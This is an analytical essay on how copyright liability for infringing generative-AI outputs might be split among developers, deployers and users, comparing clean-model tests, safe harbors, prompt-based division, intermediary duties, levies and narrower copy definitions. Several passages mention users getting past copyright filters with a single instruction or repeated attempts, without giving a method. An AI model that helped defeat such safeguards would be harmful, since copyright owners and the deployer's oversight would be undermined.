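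Cohen calls it "hopeless" to build a golden dataset large enough to train a general-purpose model from scratch, but thinks one with tens of thousands of items is feasible for fine-tuning. Differentially private training is possible without a golden dataset. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* includes VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter model trained from scratch with differential privacy. But VaultGemma's privacy guarantee applies to individual sequences of training text, so it is much weaker for a song whose lyrics appear in many sequences.

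In principle, the developer is at fault if the data wasn't golden, and the user is at fault if she wasn't blameless. In practice, nobody can measure β, not even the user. Cohen therefore suggests that the company providing the model should pay whenever the copied work appears too often in the training data, which experts could check much more easily than they could reconstruct what the user did. But famous works appear most often, so the company would also have to pay when a user deliberately sought a famous lyric.

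### When the user supplies lyrics but no melody

In *GEMA v Suno*, the prompts contained the lyrics of well-known songs but none of the music. A clean model, trained without "Forever Young", could still sing its lyrics because they are in the prompt, so the words come from the user. It would be very unlikely to produce the melody of a whole verse, so a matching melody points to the developer.

The comparison also shows why a low success rate would not excuse Suno. Suppose only one of GEMA's roughly 352 recordings for "Atemlos durch die Nacht" matched the melody, and a clean model would have matched it with probability 2^−60. The real model would then be about 2^51.5 times as likely as the clean one to match the melody.

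Experts could use the same method to test Suno's argument that the lyrics dictated much of the music. They could enter the lyrics of "Rasputin" into a clean model many times and see how often it produced the song's rhythm. If it often did, the matching rhythm would be weak evidence against Suno. The clean model's training data could include the Turkish folk song that the verse resembles, but not any cover of "Rasputin".

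Under Cohen's definition, a blameless user must be unlikely to copy any protected work, so someone who pastes in protected lyrics fails the test and loses the guarantee for the melody too. A court would do better to treat the lyrics and the music as separate works. This is mathematically possible because differential privacy limits the added risk for each work separately.

### Objections to the standards

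*Can Copyright be Reduced to Privacy?* (Elkin-Koren, Hacohen and colleagues, 2023) argues that these comparisons are both too strict and too lenient. They are too strict because copyright protects expression, not everything a model learns from a work. For example, the US Supreme Court held that a parody like 2 Live Crew's version of Roy Orbison's "Oh, Pretty Woman" can be fair use. A model that had never encountered Orbison's song would almost certainly not write the parody, so a tight limit on k would suppress it. The limit would also suppress a fact that appears in only one book.

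Letting the clean model train on Orbison's song for lawful purposes doesn't solve the problem. The real model must also stay close to the clean models for all other works, and any of those that hadn't trained on the song would make the parody just as unlikely.

The standards are too lenient when protected expression reaches a model through another work. Andy Warhol based 16 portraits of the singer Prince on a photograph by Lynn Goldsmith. A model trained on the portraits could reproduce her expression without having been trained on the photograph. Cohen's clean room solves this in principle by excluding everything that stems from a work, but a developer would have to trace every adaptation and quotation. Openly licensed text can also quote protected books, so even the small model in *Anchored Decoding* may not be completely free of protected expression.

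Cohen agrees with much of this but replies that a condition can be enough to prevent copying even if it also excludes lawful uses. That is a good answer for a developer that wants to offer users a guarantee, but it is less helpful to a court, because a developer can fail an overly strict test without having been careless.

Another objection is that no formula can decide when two works are too similar. Vyas and colleagues avoid this problem by leaving substantial similarity for the law to define, as does Cohen. But anyone who tests a real model has to measure similarity. A study by He and colleagues mainly used six measures of overlapping wording, which are a poor guide to whether a story takes another author's characters.

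Courts may also reject the legal reasoning behind near access-freeness. Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann point out that it is no defense that you would have copied the work from somewhere else. Cohen accepts this and says that if a song was in the training data and the output matches it, the song was copied, however unlikely the match was. Vyas and colleagues call it an open question how far courts will accept their approach. A probability limit would likely be more useful as evidence of reasonable care under a negligence rule than as a defense to direct infringement, which requires no fault.

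Near access-freeness also doesn't address copies inside the model. Vyas and colleagues say that a model could meet the standard even if its parameters contained the entire training set, as long as its outputs didn't reveal it. Under the Munich ruling, storing the songs in the model would still infringe. Lemley and Cooper suggest that lawmakers would ideally limit American copyright to copies that reach people, which would remove this problem in the United States.

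*Creative Ownership in the Age of AI* (Liang and Lu, 2026) proposes replacing substantial similarity with a comparison of this kind. Under the proposed rule, an output infringes a work if the model could not have generated that output without the work. Some imitations of Cormac McCarthy's style, which copyright currently permits, would therefore infringe. The rule would also allow a close copy if the model could have generated it from other works, which conflicts with the point made by Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann.

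A more modest option is to use the comparison as evidence. *DCS* (2026) adapts measures from differential privacy to detect infringement. Haviv and colleagues, who include all four critics from 2023, also want output evaluations to include this comparison. A court could weigh the result alongside the prompt and the similarity of the works. But the owner would usually need the developer's training data and a lot of computing power to build the clean model.

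## Which other ways of dividing responsibility have been proposed?

Comparing a model with a clean model can show where an output came from, but lawmakers would still have to decide who pays for it. Scholars have proposed several alternatives to strict liability, negligence and leaving the loss with users. Some would change who counts as the infringer, and others would have authors paid without having to identify an infringer.

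### Making the AI system the infringer

In Issues in Science and Technology, Michael Goodyear proposes that courts treat the AI system itself as the direct infringer. The developer provides the infrastructure and Shane provides the prompt, but the system determines the wording of the lyrics, so Goodyear reasons that the system causes the copy. The law already treats corporations as legal persons, and he thinks it could do the same for an AI system. *Litigating Against the Artificially Intelligent Infringer* (Liebesman and Cromer Young, 2020) discussed suing the machine before today's chatbots existed.

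The fiction would make everyone else's liability secondary, so it would depend on what they knew or intended. Nobody expects the system itself to pay. Developers and users who encouraged the system to infringe would be liable. So would a developer who learned of a specific problem, such as Shane's lyrics, and did nothing to prevent similar infringements. Goodyear calls this duty to prevent them "notice and revision". It suits AI better than the takedown procedure for hosting services because the developer has to change how the system behaves, not just delete one answer.

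Besides the burden on new companies, Goodyear gives three reasons not to make developers or users automatically liable:

- Providers are generally not liable merely for offering a product with substantial lawful uses.
- Nobody controls the system precisely, so liability might not deter infringement.
- The US Copyright Office won't register AI-generated works because neither the developer nor the user has enough control over the expression, and infringement depends on the same expression.

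Courts have since supported the premise of the last argument. According to Duke Law, a federal appeals court said in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025) that a purely AI-generated work can never receive a copyright, and the Supreme Court declined to review the case in 2026. But the conclusion doesn't follow, because someone who photocopies a novel infringes without being the author of anything. The point about deterrence is also weaker than it looks, because a developer can estimate how often copies occur and take steps to make them rarer, even if it can't predict which conversation will produce one.

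Oren Bracha replied in Issues that the fiction serves no purpose. Corporate personhood lets people pool their resources, but an AI system has no money and would not change its behavior if a court found it liable. Bracha would rather discuss the developer's duty openly. He also thinks a duty to respond to notices is too weak, because developers make their most important design choices before anyone can complain.

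Goodyear's proposal would also leave copyright owners unpaid for the first copies a model makes of their work. If a model returned a song's lyrics 100 times before the owner found out, the developer would owe nothing for those copies as long as it then fixed the problem. YouTube's safe harbor has a similar effect, but there the owner can at least sue the person who uploaded the song, whereas under Goodyear's proposal the direct infringer has no assets. Goodyear responds that no provider can evaluate every possible prompt and output in advance, and that acting afterwards keeps costs down for new companies. This is a fair reason to limit damages for early copies, but it only weakly supports paying nothing.

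*Cox v. Sony* created a bigger problem for notice and revision, which relies on the old knowledge-based rule for contributory liability. *Infringing Information Architectures* (Goodyear, 2024) likewise defined intent to include failing to act on a particular infringement one is aware of, if that failure is substantially certain to further it. The Supreme Court has now rejected liability on that basis. If American courts adopted the fiction today, a developer could ignore every notice, and owners would be worse off than under either ordinary answer.

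Vicarious liability might fill part of the gap, since *Cox* did not change it and a developer can supervise its own system. But Goodyear wants to avoid treating the developer like an employer, because the developer would then be liable for everything the system did. A court that accepted the fiction would have trouble explaining why a developer that controls the infringer and profits from its work is not vicariously liable.

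Congress could enact notice and revision directly, without making the AI system a legal person. If it doesn't, copyright owners will probably try to show that the company made the copy itself. Copyhype quotes the law professor Guy Rub and the attorney Aaron Moss, who both expect volitional conduct to become more important now that secondary liability is narrower.

### A safe harbor for approved safeguards

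Under a conditional safe harbor, a developer would owe no damages for accidental copies, but only if it had adopted every safeguard on a set list. Developers would therefore know what to do before the first complaint, whereas notice and revision gives them little guidance at that stage. For an image generator, the list might include removing duplicate pictures, avoiding captions that fit only one picture, and filtering outputs for famous characters.

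American courts could do something similar without a new statute. Goranin (2025), in *A Deep Look at Copyright’s Volitional Conduct Doctrine and Generative Artificial Intelligence*, proposes a jury instruction for deciding who made a copy and considers how a developer's precautions could count. Bracha's proposed negligence rule would also require reasonable precautions in the system's design. These approaches are more flexible than a list, but a developer would not know whether it had done enough until somebody sued.

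What goes on the list of safeguards would depend heavily on who writes it. Companies know most about the safeguards, but they have a reason to list what they already do, and large companies can more easily afford an expensive filter. A legislature would be more independent but slower, and the technical evidence changes quickly. Lemley and Cooper collect estimates of 0.1% to 10% for the share of training data a model memorizes, depending on the model and the technique, and they expect better techniques to find more.

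According to Feng, a new technique can become the standard of care under German tort law, and an old one can stop being adequate once people recognize its dangers. A party that chooses a different precaution has to prove that it works equally well. The same rule could apply to a safe harbor, so that a university that had trained its model to memorize very little could qualify without buying a commercial filter if it had test results showing that the training worked as well.

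One objection is that a list rewards developers for having safeguards, whether or not they work. Feng points out that a single instruction can get around a filter that looks for text matching the training data. A developer with such a filter might meet the condition while its model still produced slightly altered copies.

Lawmakers could instead base the protection on results, for instance by requiring fewer than one copy in 100,000 ordinary requests. If an auditor generates n outputs and finds no copies, the auditor can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below

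3/n

so the test would need about 300,000 clean outputs. Software can search that many for long verbatim passages. It is much worse at recognizing a character in a new pose or a melody at a different pitch, and no auditor could have people look at 300,000 pictures for every new model. A test of results would therefore work best for text, and developers might neglect the kinds of copying it missed.

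### Dividing responsibility by the prompt

Another option is to hold users responsible for copies they deliberately seek and companies responsible for the rest. Goodyear takes a similar view of extreme cases. He thinks a user may have caused the infringement by defeating a system's safeguards, or a developer by offering a system almost guaranteed to infringe. But he would attribute most cases in between to the AI system, while this rule would hold the company responsible for them.

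The company's share of responsibility could be substantial. Pager notes in *Who Is Liable for Infringing Generative AI Output?* that people first dismissed infringing outputs as improbable or as the result of adversarial prompts, but that recent studies show they occur with "nontrivial frequency". That phrase is vague, and long verbatim matches were rare in the studies of everyday requests. A company would still have good reason to reduce infringing outputs, since it could no longer blame the user when the prompt was generic.

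Each case would require evidence of what the user did. A court would want to see:

- the whole conversation, since an innocent last message may follow an hour of attempts to get around a filter;
- any lyrics, recordings or pictures that the user supplied;
- the deployer's hidden instructions, the version of the model and its settings;
- any pages the system retrieved from the web;
- any warning the user saw before publishing the output.

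The management professor who replied to Goodyear suggests that developers add automatic alerts for outputs that closely resemble protected works. Such alerts could change who is responsible. If Claude had warned Shane that his lyrics resembled "Love Story", he could hardly have called the recording an accident.

The deployer usually holds the records of users' prompts, so it should have to prove that the user sought the copy. If the records were missing, a court could presume that the prompt was generic. In *Copyright Litigation After Generative AI*, Noti-Victor (2026) makes a comparable proposal for people who sue over works they may have created with AI. Those who can't produce records of how they made the work would have to meet a higher standard of similarity. Applying this idea to prompts would encourage companies to keep good records, but also to store private conversations for years.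 It works badly for open-weight models, because the developer never receives the prompts and a user running the model at home can delete them.

A simple division would also let companies profit from requests that name a work. Suppose a chatbot returned the lyrics of any song a user named. Every user would have deliberately asked for a copy, so the company would owe nothing, although it supplied the words and could block them cheaply. The company might design its app to ask for a song title first. Lee and colleagues observe that a company's secondary liability can depend on its users' prompts, but *Cox* leaves American copyright owners little room to rely on this.

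The best answer is to let responsibility overlap. The user and the company would share liability when the user names a famous work and the model reproduces it, but the user alone would be liable after deliberately defeating an effective safeguard. The company would still have an incentive to block easy requests. Intent would be no easier to prove, however, and in a dispute over a single picture or verse, arguing about it could cost more than the loss the copy caused.

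### Duties like those of internet intermediaries

Feng's proposal, based on German tort law, avoids most of that inquiry. It would treat a company that provides an AI system much like a hosting service. The company would be liable if it negligently failed to act once it knew, or should have known, about a specific infringement.

The closest precedent is a 2013 ruling on autocomplete by Germany's Federal Court of Justice. The court treated a search engine company as directly responsible for its autocomplete suggestions, but held that its duties generally began only once it knew of a violation. If someone complained that a suggestion violated their rights, the company had to prevent such violations in future. This is a better comparison than ordinary hosting because the company's own software produced the suggestions. However, the case concerned personality rights, which protect interests such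 as reputation, and both Munich rulings reached the opposite conclusion on copyright.

Like Goodyear's rule, Feng's relies mainly on notices, but it specifies more of what should follow:

- A complaint is only an allegation, so the company may have to investigate it.
- The company would have to stop the output from reappearing, including in versions that are substantially similar.
- Filters should block only obvious infringements, to protect users' freedom of expression, and people should review the results where necessary.

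Feng gives the example of a service risky enough to need monitoring even without a complaint: the Hangzhou platform where users shared add-ons for drawing Ultraman. The base model could not draw him from a prompt with his name, but with an add-on it drew him consistently. The platform could therefore foresee the copies much more easily than the operator of a general-purpose chatbot could.

A rule based on knowledge can discourage companies from looking for problems. Feng proposes that courts should not presume a company knows of an infringement solely because it voluntarily monitors its outputs, the same protection the EU's Digital Services Act gives hosts. This would have weakened the publishers' original argument that Anthropic's safeguards alerted it to infringement. But a company that prefers not to know would still have a reason not to search its logs, because it would know about any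 particular song it found there.

Owners would also receive no compensation for copies made before the company had a duty to act. Feng accepts this because checking every output might be impossible or disproportionate for a company. That is a good argument against requiring manual review, but a less convincing one against requiring automatic checks that cost half a cent per output, like the filter in the earlier example.

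EU legislators have not settled who is responsible. Feng explains that the new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product but covers death, injury, property damage and lost or corrupted data, not copyright infringement. A separate draft, the AI Liability Directive, which the EU has withdrawn, would have applied to damage from an AI output that resulted from a provider's or user's fault. In some cases, it would have let courts presume that the fault caused the output, which would have helped copyright owners who can't inspect a model. Because the draft still required fault, it would not have made providers pay for every accidental copy.

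### Levies and collective licenses

In *Copyright, AI, and the Future of Internet Search before the CJEU* (Verfassungsblog, 2025), Philipp Hacker proposes a levy that would pay authors whether or not anyone was at fault. He thinks EU law permits AI training on works whose owners have not opted out, which leaves those owners unpaid even if a chatbot trained on their works takes readers away from their websites. Under his proposal, AI companies would pay a statutory royalty or a lump sum to the societies that collect money for authors. The amount would depend on easily verified facts, such as the type of output or whether the system is commercially available.

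Pasquale and Sun (2024) combine a levy with a right to object. AI providers would have to remove an author's works from their databases once the author had objected and documented an infringement. The levy would compensate authors who did not object. Removal would help with future models, but it would not erase a work from a model that has already memorized it.

Deciding how to share the money is hard. *ARTificial* (2024), an essay in the *Yale Law Journal*, argues that copyright law is badly suited to AI-generated content. It doubts that anyone could trace one work's contribution to a picture made by Stable Diffusion, whose training data came from a collection of 5.85 billion captioned images. Measuring memorization instead would take a lot of computing time. According to Lemley and Cooper, testing Llama models on about 0.1% of the books in Books3, itself a small part of Llama's training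 data, took more than a year of processor time.

A levy can work without tracing each output. Collecting societies could divide the money by how often people buy, stream or borrow each work. This method is crude, but models tend to memorize famous works, so much of the money would go to authors whose work a model is likely to copy. The owner of an obscure song that a model reproduced would receive little.

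The larger objection is that a levy may remove the reason to prevent copying. The service in the earlier example made 100 accidental copies among its 10 million outputs a month, and those copies did $200,000 of harm. A $50,000 filter would have stopped 90 of the copies.

| Levy | Cost to the company without the filter | Cost with the filter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 cents per output | $200,000 | $250,000 |
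| $2,000 per copy, estimated by audit | $200,000 | $70,000 |

The first levy gives a company no incentive to install the filter. The second levy restores that incentive, but someone has to measure the rate of copying. To confirm that the filter had reduced the rate to about one in a million, an auditor would need some 3 million outputs, ten times as many as in the safe harbor example.

Keeping liability for infringing outputs alongside the levy would be simpler. Hacker seems to intend this, because he also argues that the provider is responsible when a chatbot reproduces more than a very short extract of a press article. The levy would then pay for lawful training, and ordinary copyright claims would still discourage copying. But a law that replaces those claims with a levy should specify whether users are also protected. Protecting them would let someone deliberately obtain a song and publish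 it for free, while Shane could still be liable for his upload if they weren't protected.

Pamela Samuelson, whom Lemley and Cooper cite, argues that licensing would be infeasible because the value each book adds to a model is too small and uncertain to justify the cost of making deals. A collective license would avoid millions of separate negotiations, but *Comment of the European Copyright Society on the request for preliminary ruling* warns that a licensing economy would not by itself settle whether creators consent or how they share the revenue. A levy has the same weakness, since it would pay authors who don't want their work used in AI without letting them refuse.

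### Changing what counts as a copy

Lemley and Cooper would prevent the model itself from counting as an infringing copy, so that cases depend on the outputs that reach people. They don't propose a new way to divide responsibility for those outputs. Under the current Copyright Act, something can be a copy if people can perceive, reproduce or otherwise communicate a work from it. Lemley and Cooper would ideally delete "reproduced" from that definition, so that infringing outputs would still count as copies but the model's weights would not.

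Deleting one word may not be enough. Someone who gets Llama 3.1 70B to recite *Harry Potter* arguably perceives the book with the aid of a machine, which the definition would still cover. The change could also have side effects, because the same definition helps determine whether an author has recorded a work in a form that copyright protects. Lemley and Cooper themselves fear that Congress could make the law worse if it reopened the Act.

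They suggest two ways for courts to reach a similar result:

- Courts could hold that a work inside a model is not "fixed". Several have said this about the temporary copies that computers make while streaming a video. The comparison is imperfect because those copies last for seconds, while a model's weights can last for years.
- Courts could call a stored copy trivial if nobody can practically see it, much as they excuse a film that briefly shows a pinball machine in the background. However, Lemley and Cooper cite an empirical study which found that defendants who make this kind of argument usually lose.

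They mention in a footnote that a court might also find no volitional conduct, because nobody decided to store the particular work.

Any of these changes would help developers who publish their weights, since they make a new copy each time they distribute the file. Lemley and Cooper see no policy reason to treat open models as worse just because distributing them creates copies.

A developer would also have less reason to reduce memorization, since a filter would be enough to avoid liability. That seems acceptable for a model behind a well-run service. It is riskier for open weights, because anyone can run them without the filter and the developer might not be liable for the output. Lemley and Cooper's proposal works best with a rule that still requires developers to take reasonable care before releasing a model.

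### The proposals compared

The table lists each proposal as a replacement for the current rules on outputs, except the last, which would change only the rules on stored copies.

| Proposal | Compensation for authors | Prevention | Cost of proof | Effect on small developers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI system as infringer, with notice and revision | None for copies made before a notice | Weak at first, better for works that owners report | Low; the owner shows that the developer knew and failed to act | Light, if they can block reported works |
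| Safe harbor for approved safeguards | None if the developer complies | Depends on whether the safeguards work | Moderate; high if audits measure results | Good if cheaper equivalents qualify; otherwise a large fixed cost |
| Division by prompt | Good for accidental copies; uncertain when a user must pay | Strong for generic requests; weak for named works unless liability overlaps | High; needs full records and evidence of intent | Costly record-keeping; impractical for open weights |
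| Intermediary-style duties | Only after a breach of duty | Mostly after a complaint; earlier for risky services | Moderate; needs evidence of knowledge and reasonable care | Light for open-source developers; moderate for deployers |
| Levy | Regular payments, roughly shared | Weak unless payments follow the rate of copying | Low for each author; high if auditors measure copying | Light if charged per output; heavy if charged as a flat sum |
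| Narrower definition of a copy | None for stored copies; unchanged for outputs | Favors filters over reducing memorization | Lower; no dispute over what the model stores | Good for those that release open weights |
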